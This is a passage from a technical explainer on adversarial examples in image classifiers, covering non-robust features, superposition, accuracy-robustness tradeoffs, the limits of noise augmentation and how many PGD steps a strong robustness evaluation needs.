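Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. On CIFAR-10, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last row is the hardest test, because each class always receives the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes would learn, for example, to label dogs as cats, and would fail on the correctly labelled test images. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also predicts the labels of normal images.

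In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they started with an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until its features in the last layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the training image. The resulting images mainly contain features that a robust network uses. Standard training on them produced a classifier with good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. When they built the images using a standard-trained network instead, the new classifier had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

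Non-robust features could also explain transfer attacks, since two networks trained on similar images are likely to find the same weak patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples made on the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

### Objections and a rival account

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two objections from other researchers. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and that a new network can't learn to classify from, so some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features. Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations in the random-target experiment also leak a little information from robust features, which accounts for a small part of the 63.3% accuracy. That leak cannot explain the fixed-target result, where the robust features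 point to the wrong class.

Researchers also disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the account, although it accepts that non-robust features explain well why adversarial examples exist and transfer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether the features are real aspects of the world that people don't see, or artifacts. The answer makes little difference for security, because in either case the features help to predict labels, standard training uses them, and an attacker can reverse them.

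Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a different mechanism in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one slightly activates others. On ordinary images, few features are active at once, so the interference is small. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, each in the direction that disturbs the target, until the disturbances add up to a large error.

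Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition and roughly halved the average interference between features.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real classifiers is less direct. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break up a layer's activity into separate features. At the last stage, PGD images activated about 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images and 128 for FGSM images. The activity of adversarially trained versions was also easier to break up, which suggests less superposition. But they could not change superposition directly in a real network, and they acknowledge that they could not measure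 how much of the vulnerability it causes.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In the two-feature problem, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − τ, robust accuracy against a budget of 2η is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\tau .$$

With p = 0.95, this limit is 19τ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

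This happens because an attacked example of one class can look identical to an unmodified example of the other. Suppose the strong feature correctly indicates +1 and the attacker has shifted all the weak ones towards −1. The result looks exactly like an unmodified example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. To get above 95% on clean data, a classifier has to answer −1 in at least some of these cases, and it then gives the same answer under attack, which is now wrong. This combination of features arises 95% of the time under attack and 5% of the time on clean data, and the ratio of the two rates is the 19 in the formula.

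It is much less certain that photographs impose the same conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when they were plentiful. The drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since shrunk from about eight points, for Mądry and colleagues' wide network, to about one, for the top RobustBench entry. But that entry still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack, so it does not prove that a network could be both highly accurate and highly robust.

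Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but training with ordinary losses produces an accurate, fragile one. A conflict between accuracy and robustness in the data is thus enough to produce fragile classifiers, but they can also arise without one.

### When a robust network exists but training misses it

Several proofs cover this second case for two-class networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Perturbation size is measured by Euclidean length.

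Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that once such a network classifies every training example correctly, gradient flow on the usual losses drives the direction of its weights towards a point that meets the first-order conditions for solving

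$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every training example},$$

where N_θ(x) is the network's output. Training therefore tends towards small weights that still give every training example a clear score on the correct side. For a linear classifier, this puts the boundary as far as possible from the closest examples and so makes the classifier robust. Vardi and colleagues proved that in a network with a hidden layer it can do the opposite.

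Suppose, for example, the images form k clusters, each with a label y_q of +1 or −1, and the cluster centres μ_q are perpendicular vectors of length √d, where d is the number of pixel values. One solution assigns a hidden unit to each cluster, with weights 4μ_q/d and a bias of −2. The unit outputs 2 at its own centre and 0 at the others. Only one unit is active near each centre, and its slope is 4/√d, so an attacker needs a change of length about √d/2 to bring the score to zero.

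Another solution adds all the centres together into a single linear rule with weights (1/d)Σ y_qμ_q, which gives each centre a score of exactly +1 or −1, with the correct sign. But every cluster's direction now affects every score, so the rule's slope is √(k/d), and a change of length √(d/k) can bring any centre's score to zero. With 100 clusters, that length is √d/10, a fifth of what the first solution withstands, and the difference grows with the number of clusters.

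Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that networks trained by gradient flow resemble the second solution. These networks classify new images from the clusters correctly, but however wide the network is, a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/k) changes the predicted class of almost all of them. The perturbation is the same for every image apart from its sign, and it works for every network that gradient flow might reach.

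Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed ordinary gradient descent for a finite number of steps. They showed that the weights of each hidden unit approach an average of the cluster centres belonging to one class. The assumptions of the three proofs differ:

| Proof | Training data | Training method | Which images the attack flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | Nearly perpendicular images, fewer than d | Gradient flow, both layers | Training images |
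| Frei and colleagues | Clusters with nearly perpendicular centres | Gradient flow, both layers | Nearly all new images |
| Li and colleagues | Clusters with exactly perpendicular centres | Gradient descent from small random weights, first layer only | Nearly all new images |

Real photographs do not satisfy these conditions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 pixel values per image. Li and colleagues' proof also requires the number of pixel values, d, to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. Leaving constants aside, ten clusters would require ten billion pixel values per image. Li and colleagues chose this condition to simplify the calculations and do not claim it is the weakest possible. In experiments by Vardi and colleagues, the predicted perturbation still changed the classifier's prediction for almost all the examples when the data set was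 much larger than d.

Li and colleagues also proved that gradient descent finds a robust solution to their problem if each training image is labeled with its cluster instead of one of two classes. To test this idea on real images, they merged the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Under PGD, a ResNet-18 trained on the original ten labels distinguished the two groups better than one trained on the group labels. But ordinary CIFAR-10 training already uses ten labels, and the resulting networks have almost no accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so if finer labels are a remedy, they would have to be much finer than these ten.

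Some vulnerability exists before training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reviews proofs of this for networks with random weights. In fully connected networks, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, a perturbation of about 1/√d of the image's length as a vector is enough to change the classification, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is roughly 2%. A 2025 proof showed that adversarial examples also exist in random convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, but with a larger perturbation and no method for finding it. Vardi and colleagues caution that trained networks are not random, so these results cannot by themselves explain what happens after training.

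### Which explanations compete?

The linear argument and the ratio of the two gaps describe how an attack succeeds once the weights are fixed, so both are compatible with any account of how training produced those weights. The two-feature problem, for example, combines the linear argument with non-robust features.

The non-robust features explanation is compatible with the implicit-bias proofs, which concern the solution gradient descent prefers. In the cluster example, the direction Σ y_qμ_q predicts almost every label correctly, but a small change to the input can reverse its prediction, so it is a useful, non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Ilyas and colleagues emphasise the role of the data, because standard training on filtered images gave a more robust network, while Frei and colleagues emphasise the training method, because their data allow a robust solution that gradient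 flow misses. The filtering experiment cannot separate these two causes, because changing the images also changes the solution that gradient descent reaches.

Overfitting alone is harder to reconcile with the evidence as an explanation for adversarial examples. If the perturbations reflected only quirks of one training set, a new network could not have learned from them to classify 63.3% of unseen CIFAR-10 images correctly. Non-robust features cannot be the whole explanation either, given Nakkiran's examples and the proofs that adversarial examples exist even for random networks, which have not learned any features.

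The superposition explanation competes more directly with the claim that a perturbation carries weak but real evidence for the wrong class. Gorton and Lewis argue that the perturbation instead activates many unrelated features that happen to interfere with the right one. They argue that this also explains the relabelling experiment, because those features are useful in themselves and a new network can learn from them. Both explanations predict that result, so a decisive test would probably require changing the amount of superposition in a real classifier without changing its training images.

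## Why does training on random noise give so little protection?

Random noise almost never moves an image in the direction an attacker would choose. Noise augmentation therefore trains a network to ignore changes that were mostly harmless already, but does little to protect it in the few directions where the loss rises steeply.

### What averaging leaves of the gradient

For a small change δ to an image x, the loss is approximately

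$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta^\top\nabla_x L+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. Within the budget, the FGSM step δ = ε sign(∇ₓL) maximizes the middle term, which then equals ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

Noise augmentation averages the loss over many random changes η. If the noise has a mean of zero, the middle term also averages to zero, so the slope drops out. For independent noise of standard deviation σ on each pixel value, this leaves

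$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\,L(x+\eta)\approx L(x)+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H),$$

where tr(H) adds up the curvature of the loss along each pixel value. For the cross-entropy loss, curvature and slope are related. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, show that if the network's probabilities are close to the true ones, the extra term is approximately

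$$\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2^2 ,$$

or σ²/2 times the sum of the squared gradient entries. They credit the general link between noise and penalties of this kind to a 1995 paper by Chris Bishop.

Noise augmentation discourages steep gradients, but only weakly. Suppose each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 gradient entries is 0.01 or −0.01. An attack with a budget of 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.96. Noise with σ = 8/255 adds a penalty of about 0.00015, and even σ = 0.1 adds only 0.0015. Halving every gradient entry would cut the attacker's gain by 0.48, but at σ = 0.1 it would lower the training objective by only about 0.001.

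The penalty also shrinks as the network becomes confident. With two classes, the loss gradient is the difference between the two logits' gradients, multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. The penalty is proportional to the squared size of the loss gradient, so a probability of 0.0001 makes it 100 million times smaller than it would be without this factor. The logits can still be steep enough for an attack to succeed, because robustness depends on the gap between the logits divided by the size of the difference between their gradients.

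This approximation holds only for small noise. At σ = 0.1, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is typically a Euclidean distance of 5.5 from the original, and the loss can curve a lot over that distance. Stronger noise can also push a confident network into errors, which restores the penalty. But noise training also has a problem with direction, whether or not the approximation holds.

### Random directions in 3,072 dimensions

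If a linear score has 3,072 weights, all of size w, and a coin toss decides whether each pixel value changes by +ε or −ε, then each change shifts the score by +εw or −εw. Most of these shifts cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √3,072 × εw, or about 55εw. An attacker who picks every sign correctly shifts the score by 3,072εw, about 55 times as much.

The ratio depends on how the noise and the weights are distributed. Noise spread evenly between −ε and ε is weaker than coin-toss noise, so the ratio rises to about 96. If the weights follow a bell curve instead of having equal sizes, the ratio for coin-toss noise falls to about 44.

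Large shifts are extremely rare. To achieve half the worst case, a random draw would have to get three quarters of the signs right, or 2,304 of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent random numbers, puts the probability at no more than

$$e^{-n/8}=e^{-384}\approx 10^{-167}\qquad (n=3072).$$

Even a tenth of the worst case would turn up at most about once in 4.7 million draws.

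Training provides far fewer draws per image than that. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) trained its CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through the data, adding fresh noise each time. In the linear example, the most harmful of 200 coin-toss draws would typically achieve about 5% of the worst case.

Goodfellow and colleagues had made the same point in 2014. They explained that the dot product of zero-mean noise with any fixed direction is zero on average, so many noisy images are no harder to classify than the originals, and some are easier. They described adversarial training as a search for the hard examples among all the noisy ones.

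In an experiment by Roth and colleagues, uniform random noise with a budget of 4/255 lowered a standard-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 84.0% to 83.5%. PGD-10 with the same budget lowered it to 17.0%.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the argument to nonlinear classifiers. If the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the shortest possible perturbation to cross it, where n is the number of pixel values. The factor varies with the direction, since some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), gives a linear example in which the distance to the boundary stays at 0.1 regardless of the number of inputs. With 2,500 inputs, the classifier was at least 15 times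 as robust to random noise as to adversarial perturbations.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation within a randomly chosen set of m of the n input dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one possible using all n dimensions. With 1% of the dimensions, about 31 for CIFAR-10, it needs to be only ten times as long. Being able to choose the direction, even within so few dimensions, helps an attacker far more than trying many random directions.

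The proof requires a very flat boundary. For purely random noise on CIFAR-10 images, a ball touching the boundary from either side would need a radius of more than 15,000 times the image's distance from the boundary. Verifying this for a real network would be hard, but Fawzi and colleagues found that their estimates were accurate for several deep networks.

### From errors in noise to a nearby boundary

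A noise-trained network still makes some errors on noisy images, and their frequency gives an estimate of how close the boundary is. Suppose that the boundary near an image is a flat plane at a Euclidean distance r, with wrong answers everywhere beyond it. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the plane matters. For Gaussian noise, this part has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives the relation that Ford and colleagues use:

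$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies a decision boundary 0.23 from the original image. The noisy images lie about 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. The classifier can therefore be right on 99% of them and still misclassify an image very close to the original.

Ford and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different strengths of noise and tested each on unseen images with noise of the same strength. The last column below shows the formula applied to their results.

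| Noise σ | Accuracy on noisy test images | Implied distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 94.8% | 0.04 |
| 0.075 | 90.4% | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 77.5% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 62.2% | 0.08 |

A full 8/255 perturbation has a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 15 times the largest distance in the table. Some of that length may not point towards the boundary, because an L∞ attack moves every pixel value by the same amount, regardless of its gradient entry. The attack moves the image towards a flat boundary by ε‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the score. This distance is 1.74 if all the entries have the same size and about 1.39 if they follow a bell curve. It would be less than 0.11 only if the gradient were concentrated on about 13 of the 3,072 pixel values.

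The distances in the table are illustrations rather than measurements, because the calculation applies an average error rate to every image. Some images are misclassified even without noise, and others are almost always classified correctly. In a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 60% of the test images had an error rate below 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% implies a distance of 0.31, so most images were probably further from the boundary than the table suggests. But a distance of 1.74 at σ = 0.1 would require an error rate of about 10⁻⁶⁷, which is far too low to check by sampling.

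Training with stronger noise does not solve this, because accuracy falls so much between σ = 0.15 and σ = 0.25 that the implied distance shrinks. The network trained at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but misclassified 22.5% of test images. It had learned to handle noise on the training images, and this did not generalise to new ones.

Ford and colleagues also tested whether real boundaries behave like flat ones. For each test image, they found the noise strength that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction, in both ordinarily trained and noise-trained networks. Noise training mainly increased the noise a network could tolerate, whereas adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error. The adversarially trained network departed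 most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted.

Individual images can also have errors closer than the formula predicts. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network mistook 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class made the network answer "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024, although the results on noisy images had not suggested an error that close.

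A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy versions of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No shape keeps the errors farther away than a flat boundary does.

However, the theorem measures distances from the noisy images, not from the original. A network can therefore misclassify many noisy images and still resist attacks on clean ones, as Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network does. It classified 78.2% of the digits correctly under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. The thresholds in its first layer stop small perturbations but not the occasional large ones in Gaussian noise.

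### Noise-trained networks under attack

In the earliest direct comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues used MNIST digits with random noise to train a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. They then attacked it using FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, with the same 0.25 limit as the noise.

| Training images | Error rate under FGSM |
|---|---|
| No noise | 89.4% |
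| +0.25 or −0.25 added to each pixel at random | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25 | 90.4% |
| Clean images and FGSM examples | 17.9% |

Training on random noise made almost no difference, even though the noise had the same L∞ limit as the attack. The 17.9% figure overstates the benefit of FGSM training, since the accuracy of networks trained this way can collapse under PGD.

Noise training does somewhat better under PGD. *PDA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares its own augmentation method with Gaussian noise and with PGD training. The test datasets include SVHN (photographed digits) and a 200-class version of ImageNet. The table shows percentage accuracy under white-box PGD-20.

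| Data set and network | Budget | Standard training | Gaussian noise | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 8/255 | 0.17 | 11.61 | 44.78 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 12/255 | 0.00 | 2.05 | 28.03 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 43.51 | 59.62 | 64.56 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 10.37 | 30.74 | 38.30 |
| ImageNet (200 classes), AlexNet | 8/255 | 2.40 | 1.67 | 25.20 |

On CIFAR-10, training with noise of σ = 0.1 raised accuracy under PGD attack by about 11 points at 8/255 and by only 2 at 12/255. The gain at 8/255 is larger than the linear argument might suggest, but the network still misclassified almost nine in ten attacked images. Clean accuracy fell from 92.52% to 89.14%, while PGD training lowered it slightly more, to 87.60%.

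Noise training worked best on SVHN, where it gained 16 and 20 points and came within 8 points of PGD training at both budgets. The undefended network also kept 43.51% of its accuracy at 4/255, so either digits are harder to disturb than CIFAR-10 pictures or the attack missed some adversarial examples.

On ImageNet, training on noise did not help at all. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger images, which is consistent with the attacker's advantage over random noise growing with the square root of the number of pixel values. But their ImageNet experiment also used a different network and stronger noise (σ = 0.4), so image size is not the only possible cause. It is also unclear how much noise training reduced clean accuracy. One of their tables lists 43.42% for the noise-trained network and another implies 53.30%, apparently because two entries were swapped.

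Noise training did better than adversarial training in one of Yu and colleagues' tests. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for perturbations of small Euclidean length, the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 55.15% and the PGD-trained one 45.01%. Gaussian noise may be better suited to defending against perturbations measured this way than against those with an L∞ budget. The result is hard to interpret because they describe their setting c = 500 as a perturbation size, whereas in the original attack c sets the weight of misclassification relative to perturbation size.

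Ford and colleagues used a longer attack, with 100 steps of size ε/25. They found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness and that adversarial training improved it more.

Noise-trained networks have scored higher in black-box tests. In *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe their entry to a competition in which participants could design the training images but not the network or its loss function. They made 50,000 altered CIFAR-10 images by each of several methods and trained a network on each set. The competition's adversarial test images came from attacks on a group of other models, so the scores measure resistance to transferred examples. These are the accuracies of a PreActResNet-18, in per cent.

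| Training images | Clean test images | Corrupted | Transferred adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.22 | 63.53 | 37.19 |
| Gaussian noise (σ ≈ 0.07) | 93.91 | 69.71 | 64.33 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) | 96.43 | 71.62 | 54.11 |
| FGSM examples, 8/255 | 38.88 | 23.54 | 27.58 |
| PGD-20 examples, 8/255 | 73.02 | 44.10 | 78.60 |

Training with Gaussian noise had the best overall score in the comparison and raised accuracy by 27 points on adversarial images transferred from another network. Those perturbations follow the other network's gradients, so they match the target's most vulnerable directions less closely, and a modest increase in the distance to the decision boundary can be enough to stop them. A white-box PGD attacker can compute those directions from the target's own weights, so accuracy under PGD can still be low.

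The PGD row also differs from ordinary adversarial training, because Liu and colleagues made its examples once, by attacking a network trained on clean images, and did not renew them as the new network learned. The clean test images may also have been unusually easy, since 99.22% is well above the roughly 95% that ordinary networks score on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

### Applying the penalty directly

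Roth and colleagues provide a way to separate the penalty from the random noise that produces it. One of their methods, labelled "GN", could be mistaken for Gaussian noise but stands for gradient-norm regularisation. It adds the squared gradient of the loss to the training objective, with a strength λ chosen by the researcher:

$$L(x)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2^2 .$$

This is the term that remains from noise augmentation in the Taylor expansion, but the program calculates it exactly, and λ can be large without making the picture unrecognisable. The next table shows accuracy under white-box PGD with a step size of ε/5. The first two columns use 10 steps, and the third, which comes from a comparison of transfer attacks, appears to use 40.

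| Training | MNIST, 32/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.8% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 90.0% | 46.7% | 11.2% |
| Clean images and PGD examples | 98.3% | 57.8% | 40.5% |

At the smaller CIFAR-10 budget, penalising the squared gradient recovered nearly three quarters of the gain from adversarial training and lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points. Random noise is an inefficient way to apply this penalty, because the penalty's strength depends on σ² and a larger σ also obscures more of the image.

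At 8/255, the penalty gave no benefit. Roth and colleagues had chosen its strength to preserve clean accuracy, which fell by only one point, and they report that better results under attack would have lowered it further. The penalty also uses the slope only at the training images, which is a poorer guide to the loss near the edge of a larger box. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy here, to 77.7%, compared with 84.3% for standard training.

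The undefended network's accuracy of 11.2% is well above the 0.17% that Yu and colleagues measured at the same budget. The networks differ, but the attack may also have been weaker. If it was, the other accuracies in that column are also too high.

### Where noise training works well

Noise augmentation is much better at its original purpose, keeping a classifier accurate on imperfect images. CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with many kinds of common corruption, each at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues trained networks on images with added Gaussian noise, whose σ varied at random up to a maximum of 0.1 or 0.4. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over the five severity levels.

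| Corruption | Standard training | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.4 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 76.3 | 81.2 | 74.7 | 80.9 |
| Shot noise (as in dim light) | 59.3 | 91.8 | 84.6 | 82.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 90.0 | 82.9 | 85.4 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 58.9 | 41.5 | 77.0 |

Training on the milder noise did slightly better overall than adversarial training, which takes far more computation. It raised accuracy on shot noise by more than 30 points, but adversarial training did better on every type of blur.

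Noise training lowered accuracy, however, when the contrast of the images changed. At the most severe level, the network trained with noise up to 0.1 classified 19.4% of the images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the standard network. Fog had a similar but smaller effect. One plausible reason is that random noise mostly obscures fine detail, so training on it makes a network rely on broad differences in brightness, which fog and low contrast weaken. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that noise training on CIFAR-10 reduced sensitivity to fine patterns but left the network more sensitive to broad ones than PGD training did.

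The amount of noise also mattered in their corruption tests. Training with noise of σ = 0.1 cut VGG16's error rate on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 46.22% to 16.39%. With σ = 0.4, the error rate was 25.86%, and the errors on blur, weather and digital corruptions all rose well above those of the undefended network.

The accuracy gained by training on noise can be specific to the exact form of the noise. On ImageNet, Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network correctly classified 57% of images under the most severe Gaussian noise when the program added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the public copies of the same test, which had gone through JPEG compression. The two sets look almost the same to a person.

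Measuring accuracy on noisy images can also help expose a false defence. Some published methods appeared robust because of gradient masking, where the gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that still exist. Ford and colleagues tested several of these methods on ImageNet, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input, and found that they did not improve accuracy under Gaussian noise. They recommend this test because it needs no attack and is much easier to do correctly. However, passing it is weak evidence of security, since models trained with noise augmentation pass easily and still lose most of their accuracy under PGD.

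## How many PGD steps make a test strong enough?

A few PGD steps can be enough to show that a classifier is fragile, because any misclassified image within the perturbation budget is an adversarial example, however crude the search that found it. On a standard-trained CIFAR-10 network, seven steps lowered accuracy nearly as much as 20 did.

Robustness is harder to establish than vulnerability, because a classifier may label an attacked image correctly either because no adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation or because the attack failed to find one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. Attack strength therefore matters most when the reported accuracy is well above zero, as with the 11.61% that Yu and colleagues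 measured for a noise-trained network.

### How far the steps can reach

Each PGD step moves a pixel value by α, so k steps can move it by at most kα. Seven steps of 2/255 from the original image can move it by up to 14/255, which is enough to reach the edge of an 8/255 budget but less than half of a 32/255 budget. If a researcher raises the budget beyond kα without changing k or α, the attack can't use the extra room, and accuracy may level off for reasons unrelated to the network.

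A random start can double the distance a value has to move. A value that starts at −8/255 and should end at +8/255 has to move 16/255, which takes eight steps of 2/255. With seven steps, the one value in eight that starts below −6/255 can't reach +8/255. Twenty steps cover 40/255, which is enough from any starting point.

On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, although the box is 0.6 wide. That is enough to cross the allowed range for most pixels, because they are nearly black or nearly white and clipping rules out about half of the box.

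### When the loss stops rising

An attack that can reach every part of the box may still stop before it finds the most harmful point. The gradient changes as the image changes, and later steps can correct the direction of earlier ones. The attack has converged when further steps no longer raise the loss. In 20 runs that Mądry and colleagues plotted for single images, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a small number of steps.

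"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that raising the number of PGD steps from seven to 20 lowered the accuracy of its wide adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 50.0% to 45.8%, though some of that drop may come from the greater total distance that 20 steps can cover. The paper uses PGD-20 as its hardest test because other settings did not lower accuracy much further. It also tests its adversarially trained MNIST network with different numbers of steps and random restarts, at a perturbation budget of 0.3.

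| Attack | Runs per image | Total steps per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD-40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD-100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD-40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD-100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The strongest of these attacks takes 50 times as many steps as a single run of PGD-40. It lowers accuracy by only 3.9 points more, but this increases the error rate by more than half, from 6.8% to 10.7%.

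*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) records the step at which PGD first changed a network's answer. Durgule used three methods to train a small network with two convolutional layers, then attacked each version on 3,000 correctly classified images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. The attacks used 20 steps and a budget of 0.1.

On the standard-trained version, failures were concentrated at the first step, which moves each pixel value by only 0.025. The random start may have caused some of them, since it adds noise of up to 0.1 before that step. On the version adversarially trained at a budget of 0.1, failures were spread across the 20 steps. On the version trained at 0.2, many images survived all 20.

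Durgule concludes that failure times distinguish levels of robustness better than the average loss does. The two adversarially trained versions ended with similar losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 60 points apart. However, the losses come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies were also similar (72.98% and 75.26%), so the comparison does not show that the loss was misleading. Those accuracies imply that about 85% or more of the images each version classifies correctly stay correctly classified under attack, which limits how much the failure times could differ.

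The study has a single author and covers one data set and one small network, but its result for standard training is consistent with the CIFAR-10 figures.

### What restarts add

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different starting points ended with very similar losses, yet 20 runs of PGD-40 fooled their MNIST network more often than a single run did. This can happen because a small difference in loss is enough to change the network's prediction when an image is close to the decision boundary.

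If a single run has probability p of fooling the network on some image, the image survives r independent runs with probability

$$(1-p)^r .$$

For p = 1%, the image survives 20 runs 82% of the time but 1,000 runs about 0.004% of the time. Adding steps to one run may not help with such an image, because the run has already settled at a point that does not fool the network.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that raising the number of steps to 100 lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9%. He used only 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the choice of images could explain part of the drop.

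According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), restarts help most attacks, particularly against networks trained to be robust, because they search more of the box. They also take a lot of computation. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that purely random starting points slow the search and that giving every image the same number of steps wastes computation. It proposes spending fewer steps on the images that are hardest to attack, so that the same total number of steps causes more misclassifications.

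### Step sizes that stall

Running PGD for more steps does not guarantee a stronger attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call it misleading to judge an attack by its number of steps. They ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The runs tended to level off at a lower loss than Croce and Hein's adaptive method, Auto-PGD (APGD), reached.

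Part of the reason is that the sign function moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient entry by the full α, even if its best value is closer, so the image can jump back and forth around a maximum. Smaller steps are more precise but take longer to cross the box. At α = ε/100, a value may need 200 steps to get from one edge to the other.

APGD starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and more often after that. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the highest loss found so far has not increased since the last check, unless it already halved the step size at that check. After halving, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. Each step also carries over a quarter of the previous movement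 as momentum.

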